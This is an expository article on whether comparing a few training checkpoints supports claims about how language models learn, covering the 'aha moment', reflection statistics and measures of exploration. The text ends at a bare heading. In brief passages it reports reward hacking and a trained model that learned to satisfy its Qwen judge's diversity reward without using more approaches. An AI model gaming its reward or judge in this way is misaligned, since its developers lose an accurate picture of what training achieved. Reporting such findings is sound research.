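# Following one problem across training checkpoints as evidence about how language models learn

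## What it means to follow one problem through training

A language model learns through thousands of small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and each one can be run as a model. Researchers can therefore study how a skill or habit arises by giving an early checkpoint and a late one the same question and comparing the answers. Sometimes they do this for a single problem, print the answers side by side, and draw a conclusion about how language models learn, but whether the answers support that conclusion is less clear than it seems.

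In an invented example, a team trains a model on mathematics and saves checkpoints after 50, 200, 400 and 800 training steps. It gives each checkpoint one attempt at the same competition problem: how many subsets of {1, 2, …, 12} contain no two consecutive numbers? At step 50, the model starts listing subsets, abandons that, tries inclusion–exclusion over neighbouring pairs, abandons that too, then counts the subsets by size and gets 376 because it omits the empty set. At step 200, it works through some small cases, then switches to counting by size and gets 377, the correct answer. At step 400, it starts counting by size, then switches to a recursion and gets 377 again. At step 800, it writes down the recursion in its first line (each count is the sum of the two before it) and finishes a few lines later.

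The four transcripts show the variety within individual answers, whereas the obvious caption for them, "models explore early and exploit later", describes a change over the whole of training and in models generally. Exploration here means spreading attempts over different approaches, and exploitation means concentrating them on approaches that have already earned reward. Researchers measure both in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

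### Training, checkpoints and runs

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented example, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on selected text. In post-training, the reasoning models first imitated worked answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

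In RLVR, the model attempts problems and an automatic checker rewards it when the final answer is right. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a question asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The reward is 1 if the checker extracts 77 from the response. In this basic form, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Most arguments about exploring and exploiting concern this stage of training.

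A training run is one complete training process, with its own settings, data order and random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it influences when each problem comes up and which answers the model tries. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce models with different weights, which may also behave differently.

A checkpoint comes from the middle of a training run that was planned to continue, so its performance can understate how good a model with that much training could be. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token pretraining run with models whose entire pretraining lasted 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. They had seen as much text but had not gone through a full learning-rate schedule, the planned change in how much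 each training step adjusts the model.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model generates its answer to a problem one token at a time instead of retrieving a stored answer. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. The model then continues from the text with that token added, so a different draw in the first line ("Let us list" instead of "Let a(n) be") can lead to a different approach. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Near zero, the program almost always takes the most probable token, while higher values make it more likely to draw an improbable one.

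The differences can go well beyond wording. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 16 answers from one model to a programming question about the smallest difference between array elements at least a given distance apart. Those answers used three routes, but after reinforcement learning, all 16 answers used one of those three. A single answer from the earlier model would have shown only one route, and if that was the route the trained model used, nothing would have appeared to change.

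A checkpoint's solve rate on a problem is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. For a single problem, this is the same as pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the solve rate is p and the answers are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a solve rate of 25 per cent has a pass@8 of about 90 per cent. On a benchmark, researchers average either quantity over all the problems.

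Since p can't be observed directly, pass@k has to be estimated from samples. In *Lecture 12* of the same course, Lambert explains the usual method, which is to sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible selections of k answers would contain at least one of them. With 4 correct answers out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 96 per cent. Putting the observed 25 per cent into the formula above gives 90 per cent, which illustrates why small samples need the more careful calculation. A solve rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the checkpoint and the problem. For example, a higher temperature can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

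### What one update does

Random sampling also drives the learning. In a single RLVR update, the current model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm scores each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average. GRPO, a widely used method that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes concisely, subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. A real update does this for a batch of problems at once.

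This procedure rewards whole answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods without a separate model for judging partial answers give every token in an answer the same score. If the model tries two dead ends and then finds a method that works, the update makes the dead ends more probable along with the solution. A habit such as announcing a second method may therefore become more common because it helps, or merely because it often appears in answers that were right for other reasons.

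When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. At a solve rate of 5 per cent, this happens in about two groups out of three. Very hard and very easy problems therefore teach the model little directly, although their solve rates can still change because of what the model learns from other problems. Solve rates on benchmark problems can change in the same way, even though researchers normally try to keep those problems out of the training set. If the subset problem comes from a benchmark, the invented model improved on it by practising on other problems.

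### From four transcripts to a general claim

Five inferences lie between the four answers about subsets and the sentence "models explore early and exploit later".

1. The text reveals the behaviour. The step-50 answer contains three methods, and a reader concludes that the model was searching among them. Perhaps it was, or perhaps it had picked up a way of writing in which people often try something else.
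2. One answer reveals the checkpoint's habit. For all the transcript tells us, the step-50 model goes straight to the recursion in four answers out of ten.
3. Four checkpoints reveal a trend. The team has not looked at step 100 or step 600, where the model may do something that fits no simple story.
4. One problem stands for all problems. This one happens to have a very short solution by recursion. On a problem without a shortcut, the same model might try more methods late in training than it did early.
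5. One run stands for training in general. Another seed, another starting model or another reward could have produced a different history.

Results from a few checkpoints can suggest a steady trend even when performance rose and fell between them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two reinforcement learning runs on 354 families of mathematics problems, first at the start and step 180, then at checkpoints in between. In both runs, one measure of success fell below the starting model's level before recovering, a drop that the endpoints alone did not show.

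The team also chose what to print. It may have gone through forty problems to find a clear example, or read several answers from each checkpoint and kept the one that was easiest to follow. It may have picked steps 50, 200, 400 and 800 after seeing the results. These choices are ordinary when the aim is to illustrate a point, but they can bias all five inferences, and they tend to bias them toward the pattern the team already had in mind.

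Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained a model to carry out long tasks on a computer and followed one benchmark task, regex-chess, through training steps 0, 40, 80 and 120. The task is to write a list of text-replacement rules that turns any chess position with White to move into all the legal positions that can follow. They show one attempt per checkpoint. The attempts passed 1, 1, 2 and 4 of the task's four tests, and an automated assessment counted 2 of 8, 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and 5 of 5 work stages as successful. From this trend they conclude that their method has the potential to give a model capabilities it originally lacked.

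The case shows specific errors in individual attempts. The step-40 program missed checks from knights because its offsets were one too large, and the step-80 program allowed castling out of check. The case is much weaker as evidence of a trend. The total number of stages changes between attempts because the model writes a new plan each time. The first attempt ended when it reached a time budget of 7,200 seconds, while the step-40 attempt reached a budget of 20,000, so some of the difference may be due to time rather than training. Wang and colleagues average five attempts per task for their benchmark scores, but the case doesn't show how much five attempts at this task would have varied.

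### Why such cases are common, and why they matter

This is partly because researchers have little else to work with. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *BODHI* that popular vendors do not release checkpoints from within post-training, and they trained and published most of the checkpoints they used themselves. Lambert names MiMo, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, as one of the few open-weight reasoning models with clear checkpoints from that stage. Olmo 3 is the main exception, because Ettinger and colleagues released every stage and checkpoint. Even so, the public material has gaps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which uses the Olmo 3 series, could not place the final checkpoint on the time axis because its step number is undocumented, and it had two training seeds only for a run of its own. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, one of the two runs has no result for step 30 because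 nobody kept the checkpoint.

Cost is the other large obstacle. Reasoning models write long answers, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which examines the development of Olmo 3 beyond pretraining, finds that generating text dominates both running time and energy use. The invented case needed four answers, but a study with 20 checkpoints, 500 problems and 16 answers to each problem at every checkpoint would need 160,000. Repeating it over three training runs would need 480,000, in addition to the expense of the runs themselves. Ettinger and colleagues continued their best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the rate they use for another estimate, that comes to roughly 226,000 dollars.

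People can read four transcripts, but nobody reads 160,000. Watching a model drop a bad idea is also more vivid than looking at a plot of averages, which must be part of why a single passage from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the "aha moment", became so famous.

These stories influence how people train models. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to open several parallel lines of reasoning inside an answer. During training, the average position of these parallel blocks moved towards the end of the answer. Zheng and colleagues interpreted this as a shift from exploring for a solution to verifying one, and illustrated it with one early and one late transcript. They then tested a two-phase recipe in which the reward periodically favoured parallel reasoning for 200 steps and then depended on accuracy alone. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked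 at 25.6 per cent, above that of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

The position curve is better evidence than the two transcripts because it averages over many answers. But it only records where a block appears, and the claim about the block's purpose depends on interpretation. Zheng and colleagues used the reward to impose early exploration, so their recipe's success suggests that forcing a model to explore first can help. It doesn't show whether models explore first without being forced to.

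Other accounts also divide training into stages, but they don't all put the stages in the same order. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which models acquire basic skills quickly and learn to plan slowly. It also describes a theoretical analysis in which early training mostly reinforces options the model already favours, and better but rarer ones surface only after long exploration. That analysis is close to the reverse of the caption on the invented case. Which of the two accounts a developer believed would change when they encouraged variety during training.

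The same problem arises in timing unwanted behaviour, where mistakes matter more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, lists predicting failure modes and guiding interventions in training among the reasons to compare checkpoints. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tracks it using three seeds per training environment and a fixed rule that selects the next checkpoint whose reward exceeds that of the last one selected by a set amount. In one environment, a word-chain task, this gave 35 checkpoints. A developer who relied instead on four transcripts from one run could easily conclude that the hacking starts later than it does, and watch the wrong part of training.

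## How the "aha moment" claim fared when tested on many problems

The best documented case of a general claim resting on one striking transcript comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that had only been pretrained. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required layout, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

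The transcript comes from an intermediate checkpoint. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, with a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation in x. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents this as a model learning to rethink, and concludes that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught them.

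After the aha moment, the model squares both sides, as it did the first time, and considers squaring them again. A better approach is to treat the fourth-degree equation as a quadratic in a, which factorises and gives the one valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The printed excerpt ends without this approach or a final answer, so it doesn't show whether the pause led to a new method or a correct answer.

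DeepSeek's researchers also counted reflective words during training and found that the words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are much better evidence than one passage, but the answers were also getting longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's figure is a count per answer, an eightfold increase in length could explain the entire rise in reflective words.

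The spike in "wait" also occurred close to a change in the training settings. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which its researchers say made answer length and performance jump. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". Liu and colleagues suggest another mechanical cause of the growth. A common form of GRPO divides each answer's effect on the update by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. When they removed this division and another scaling step in their own training, wrong answers became substantially shorter.

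### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning creates the habit of reconsidering, the base model should lack it. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 685-billion-parameter model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They sampled eight answers to each question, searched them for a short list of phrases that suggest reflection, such as "recheck" and "think again", and also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers contained reflection. They combined the two methods because each produced false positives, and they left "wait" off the list because it often appeared without reflection.

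The base model already reflected on a fair number of questions. In one answer, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A question counted if any of its eight answers contained reflection, so the result shows that the base model could reflect but is weaker evidence of how often it did. R1-Zero reflected more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a behaviour the base model already had.

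Liu and colleagues also checked whether answers with reflection were more accurate. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This is roughly the result to expect if reflection made no difference on average, although the share of questions doesn't measure how large the differences were.

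Other early studies also found reflection before reinforcement learning. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a pilot study by Liu's group that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before training began. It also cites a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways during training but never used the human-sounding exclamations. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found reflection in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, though much less often than in a version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. In a more controlled test, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer, measured whether they recovered, and found that this ability appeared consistently during pretraining.

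*Inherited, Not Invented* examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. In the Olmo 3 series, the word was almost absent through the main stage of pretraining and reached about 4 per thousand after the next stage, whose text included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. A spike in "wait" is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning introduced the habit, because the word's frequency depends heavily on the model's earlier training text.

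### The same training changed different models differently

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models with the same training settings, but adjusted the difficulty of the problems and the prompts to suit each model. GPT-4o then labelled the models' answers to olympiad problems for behaviours including verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach). Accuracy improved in all ten models, but the behaviours did not change in the same way across models.

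In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0 to about 50 per cent of answers. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B roughly tripled or quadrupled their use of verification. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the start and barely changed. Mistral-7B rarely showed them at any point, and its longer answers were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Someone comparing an early and a late transcript could have found a clear example of DeepSeek's account in Mistral-Small-24B, or no apparent change in Qwen2.5-7B.

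The Mistral-Small-24B result also depends heavily on the measure. *Inherited, Not Invented* examines the same trained model and finds almost no use of "wait" before or after training. The model may have learned to check its work without announcing it. GPT-4o may also have overcounted these checks, since one of the two AI judges in that paper reported a trend opposite to the one in human labels. The two studies used different problems, so their results can't be compared directly.

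At least one other run fits DeepSeek's account. *SRPO* (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in which checking and reflection were rare early on and gradually became more frequent. However, it counts answers that contain any of several reflection patterns, and longer answers would tend to raise that count anyway.

### A million answers from successive checkpoints

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed reconsideration through training on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on three kinds of task: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They evaluated 20 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 950. At each one, they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures between 0 and 0.7. With 500 mathematics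 problems, 130 clues and 500 Rush Hour boards, this produced 723,200 answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, tested on mathematics at ten checkpoints each, added another 320,000.

The researchers looked for reasoning shifts, or changes of course within an answer. An answer counted only if it contained an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "I was wrong", and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially revised its plan. Switching from one method to another qualified, but correcting a small arithmetic error did not.

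A formal "Aha!" moment had to meet a stricter definition, which applies to a pair consisting of one problem and one checkpoint:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the solve rate on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of answers containing a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At this checkpoint, answers containing a shift are correct more often than answers to the problem overall, by more than δ₃.

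The definition makes it possible to count cases that fit the popular reading of the DeepSeek transcript, in which the model used to fail and seldom reconsidered, but now does better when it reconsiders. Such cases were very rare. In mathematics at temperature 0.7, only 92 of 16,000 pairs qualified, even with the two earlier-checkpoint thresholds relaxed to a quarter. They were rare partly because of the definition, since a few early successes or shifts disqualify a problem for the rest of training.

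With only eight answers per pair, an "aha moment" can also depend on a single answer. In one example from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, the only answer that contained a shift was also the only one marked correct, which gives a measured gain of 87.5 percentage points. The final answer shown is −1/27, but the correct answer is 27, so even this case may be a grading error.

Ordinary shifts are more informative because they are much more common, occurring in 6.31 per cent of all answers. Across the three tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers were correct 2.57 per cent of the time when they contained a shift and 16.44 per cent of the time when they did not. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also report that shifts did not become more frequent with training, and they found no consistent trend towards shifts helping at later checkpoints.

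The evidence on that last point is mainly a plot of the accuracy gap at each checkpoint. The gap stays near zero or below. The regression for training stage accounts for the step number but estimates a single effect of shifts for the whole run, so it couldn't have detected a change from harmful to helpful.

### Why the raw gap is misleading

Most of the gap in accuracy between answers with a shift (2.57 per cent) and those without (16.44 per cent) comes from combining three different tasks. Rush Hour supplied about 83 per cent of the answers with a shift but only 41 per cent of those without, and the model almost never solved a board either way. If answers with and without a shift had been equally accurate within each task, the pooled figures would still have been about 5 per cent and 16 per cent. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 14 percentage points.

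Separating the tasks only partly controls for difficulty, because a hard mathematics problem may produce both more shifts and more wrong answers than an easy one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore also compared answers to the same problem, using a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. The table shows both comparisons, with checkpoints and temperatures combined. The last two columns give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between answers with and without a shift.

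| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Raw difference | Difference within problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | +10.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

For mathematics, the difference shrinks by more than half in every model and by more than three quarters in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the raw difference was due to which problems prompted shifts, but a clear negative difference remains. The crossword estimate is positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

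An appendix lists much smaller effects, between 0.3 and 1.1 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics at the three lower temperatures. Each equals the raw difference multiplied by the share of answers with a shift, so they don't appear to be within-problem estimates, and they aren't evidence that the difference nearly vanishes at low temperatures.

### A shift can mark an error without causing it

Even two answers to the same problem can differ in how sound their reasoning was before the shift. There is more reason to change course after a mistake, so many answers with shifts will already have contained mistakes.

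Suppose a model writes 100 answers to one problem. Sixty are correct, with no mistakes or shifts in approach, and the other 40 contain a mistake. In 20 of those, the model shifts its approach and gets six right. The remaining 20 have no shift and end up wrong. Answers with a shift are then correct 30 per cent of the time, and answers without one 75 per cent. Shifts look very harmful, although each one either helped or made no difference. The useful comparison would be between the 20 flawed answers with a shift and the 20 without one.

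*Inherited, Not Invented* provides direct evidence that reflective words can follow errors. It gave checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model partly written solutions, some correct and others with an inserted arithmetic error. At the last checkpoint, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7 per cent of the cases with an error and 25.4 per cent of those without. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1 and 19.9 per cent. In this run, "wait" became more closely associated with errors as training went on, which supports part of DeepSeek's account.

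d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried causing reconsideration. After a first attempt, they queried the model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. In smaller tests of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 percentage points and Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2. Some of the gains could come from having a second attempt. Still, they show that prompted reconsideration can go with higher accuracy in the very models whose spontaneous shifts go with lower accuracy.

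### How far the negative result reaches

The models in this study were far smaller than R1-Zero and learned far less. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31 to 35 per cent in mathematics and from 7.7 to 10 per cent on crosswords, and stayed near zero on Rush Hour. Llama 3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 40.2 to 48.4 per cent. With gains this small, training may not have gone far enough to make reconsideration more common or more useful.

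The conditions also left less room for an "aha moment". Unlike R1-Zero's base model, the models were already tuned to follow instructions, and their mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands. The prompts also encouraged reconsideration. The mathematics prompt included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Some of the shifts may reflect these prompts rather than a habit acquired in training.

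The detector depends on wording, so it misses any change of plan that the model makes without announcing it. Annotators found no qualifying shifts in 100 answers that contained no cue, but these answers all came from one small model on mathematics. GPT-4o was also told to be conservative because "these events are rare", which could lower the measured rate. On a validation set of 20 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18. Even people find it difficult to decide what counts as a shift, since pairs of annotators agreed only about 70 per cent of the time.

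To check that the findings weren't specific to small models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1, a later model that DeepSeek trained in several stages. They again found few shifts on MATH-500, and lower accuracy when shifts occurred. But the shift rate is 0.00 to 0.25 per cent in their text and about 5 per cent in their tables.

R1 also solved only about 54 per cent of the problems in this test. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, a smaller model trained on R1's answers solved 89.5 per cent of the same benchmark and wrote "wait" more than three times per thousand tokens. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably kept R1 from working as it normally does, so the test is weak evidence about large reasoning models.

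### What is left of the claim

The transcript still shows that a model can write an "aha moment" passage after training that rewarded only the final answer and its format. One good example is enough to establish that this can happen, and no later study disputes it.

The general claim was that aha moments are common, improve answers and become more frequent or more useful with training. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results contradict all of this for the small models they trained, except that the effect on accuracy is unclear for crosswords. Among larger models, whether reflection increased with training depended on the run. R1-Zero and Mistral-Small-24B came to reflect more than their base models, while Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed. It is uncertain how much reflection contributes to the accuracy of the models that do more of it, because most of the available comparisons don't separate the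 effect of reconsidering from the effect of the difficulty that prompted it.

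## How exploring and exploiting are read off a model's answers

The reasoning shifts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted are exploration within a single answer. Researchers also use "exploration" to mean differences between several answers to the same problem, or a change in the model over training. One of these can increase while another decreases.

Suppose a team samples ten answers to the subset problem from an early checkpoint and ten from a late one. In every early answer, the model tries listing subsets, then inclusion–exclusion, and drops both before counting the subsets by size. Each late answer uses only one method. Five use the recursion, three count by size, and two split the set into halves and combine the results.

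The number of methods within each answer falls from three to one, while the number of routes to the final result across answers rises from one to three. A single answer can't show how much answers differ from each other, so a reader who saw any single transcript from each checkpoint would see only the fall and naturally conclude that the model had stopped exploring.

The third meaning concerns the policy, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. A policy spreads when it gives weight to a wider range of approaches and narrows when it concentrates on a few. In the example, the policy spreads on one problem, but it might narrow on most other problems in the benchmark. "Models explore early and exploit late" is usually a claim about the policy as a whole, which researchers can only measure indirectly.

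### Token entropy

Token entropy is the measure that training software most often records. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is −Σ p ln p. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while one token at 99 per cent and another at 1 per cent give 0.06. Researchers average the entropy over all positions and many answers, and often treat a fall in the average as a loss of exploration.

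The formula doesn't account for what the tokens mean. An even choice between "so" and "therefore" has the same entropy as an even choice between starting a recursion and starting a list. Answer length is another complication, since *PEAR* (2025) found that average entropy and answer length rose together in every model family and benchmark it examined.

Average entropy also depends on how often the model is right. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six variants of RLVR and measured entropy separately in correct and failed answers. Failed answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. They also did when compared with correct answers to the same questions, although for two of the models the difference could have been chance.

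As a result, entropy can fall because the model fails less often. Suppose correct answers have an average entropy of 0.3 and incorrect ones 0.6. If the solve rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the overall average drops from 0.54 to 0.36, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

Entropy over complete answers doesn't focus on single tokens, but it has a similar weakness. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Diversity* that there are far more ways to be wrong than right, so high entropy may mostly reflect varied mistakes. They propose effective entropy, which sums −π ln π over correct answers only, where π is the probability of a complete answer. But effective entropy also tends to rise as correct answers become more probable overall, so they measured the variety of strategies separately.

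### Pass@k

Some researchers treat pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, as a measure of exploration. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes pass@1 as rewarding exploitation and pass@k with a larger k as rewarding exploration, because with more attempts a model can get credit for a correct answer it rarely produces. The paper uses no k above 32, since with very many attempts flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance.

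For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the solve rate, so it doesn't show whether a model always uses the recursion or has five different approaches. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options gives a pass@8 of about 90 per cent, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k analysis.

Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k adds useful information to pass@1. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both pass@1 and pass@8 are 50 per cent. If it instead solves every problem half the time, pass@1 is still 50 per cent but pass@8 is 99.6 per cent. The difference shows how many problems the model can solve at least some of the time, but not how many ways it can solve each one.

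### Counting approaches

The most direct measure is the number of different approaches among a model's correct answers to a problem. This requires a rule for what makes two approaches different. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two solutions as different if they diverge meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or the viewpoint they take, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

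Lee and colleagues asked 17 annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field to apply this rule to 80 pairs of correct solutions. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs. The researchers settled the rest themselves and used the labels to test two common automatic measures. One compares the two-word sequences in the solutions, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

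Both measures sometimes made different approaches look similar and the same approach look different. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the conditions and format the answer in similar ways. The median overlap in words was 61 per cent, and the measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems where the overlap was high. Small changes in wording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were also enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different ones.

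In a larger test, Lee and colleagues added other measures, including the share of distinct equations. These generally scored a set of solutions with two approaches as more varied than a set with one, but were much less reliable at distinguishing three approaches from two, or four from three. If such a measure rises during training, the model may only be writing up the same solution in new ways.

A simple count of approaches can't exceed the number of correct answers, so a checkpoint that solves a problem twice in 16 attempts can show at most two. The count may therefore rise over training just because the solve rate does. Lee and colleagues avoid this by estimating the expected number of approaches in a fixed number of correct answers, usually 16. Fu and colleagues likewise match the number of correct answers before comparing models.

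The count also ignores how evenly the model uses its approaches. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number, exp(−Σ q ln q), where q is the share of valid correct answers that use each approach. In the invented example, the late checkpoint's split of five, three and two gives an effective number of 2.8. A split of eight, one and one would give 1.9, although both splits include three approaches.

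One of the RLVR variants in that study, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the final models retained 84 and 86 per cent of the original effective number of approaches. Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting number, because the effective number can't fall below one. A model that began with 1.2 effective approaches would retain 83 per cent even if it ended up using only one. GTPO also retained less than the other five variants at both model sizes, so its very low entropy may have been a real sign of lost variety.

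Neither kind of count shows which approaches the model never finds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks for these by comparing models' strategies with a reference set of human solutions from AoPS, an online mathematics community, and reports the share of known strategies that each model finds.

### Language models as judges

Grouping thousands of answers by approach is too much work for people, so researchers usually give the task to another language model. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which matched the human labels on 85 per cent of the 80 pairs. It differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs where both had agreed, so it must have matched the researchers' own decision on only six of the 16 disputed pairs. The model is therefore good at judging clear cases but unreliable on borderline ones.

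Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B in several ways for 100 steps, and the table shows some of the results. Pass@32 comes from olympiad problems. The number of approaches is an average for 16 correct answers and comes from 150 easier problems that allow several solutions. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Training | Pass@32 | Approaches (GPT-5.2 judge) | Approaches (Qwen judge) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
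| None (base model) | 60.3% | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied text | 65.9% | 1.52 | not reported |
| Reward from the Qwen judge | 65.0% | 1.43 | 1.66 |

Pass@32 rose in all three trained models while the number of approaches fell. The two measures come from different problems, but the result still shows that a higher pass@k doesn't guarantee more varied methods. The two can also be correlated, as in Yu and colleagues' study, where trained models that kept more approaches tended to have a higher pass@64. This pattern rests on only six models of one size and five of the other.

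DIVER is a training method that gives the model extra reward for varied answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) introduced it and used pass@32 as evidence of wider exploration. In Lee and colleagues' test, the version that rewards varied text preserved textual variety, but about 81 per cent of the increase in that variety between steps 25 and 100 came from pairs of answers that used the same approach.

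One remedy is to reward different approaches directly. During training, Lee and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to group each problem's correct answers by approach, and gave a larger bonus to answers in smaller groups. In the version shown in the table, each answer in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, so an answer with a unique approach earned 1 and each of four answers with the same approach earned 0.5.

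The bonus backfired. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted 38 per cent fewer approaches than in the base model, and fewer than with ordinary GRPO. The Qwen judge counted only 18 per cent fewer than in the base model. GPT-5.2 had counted more approaches than Qwen before training but counted fewer afterwards. Two other versions of the bonus had the same result. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge would accept, without using more approaches. A judge that supplied the reward is therefore a poor choice for measuring what the training achieved.

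### Hidden states

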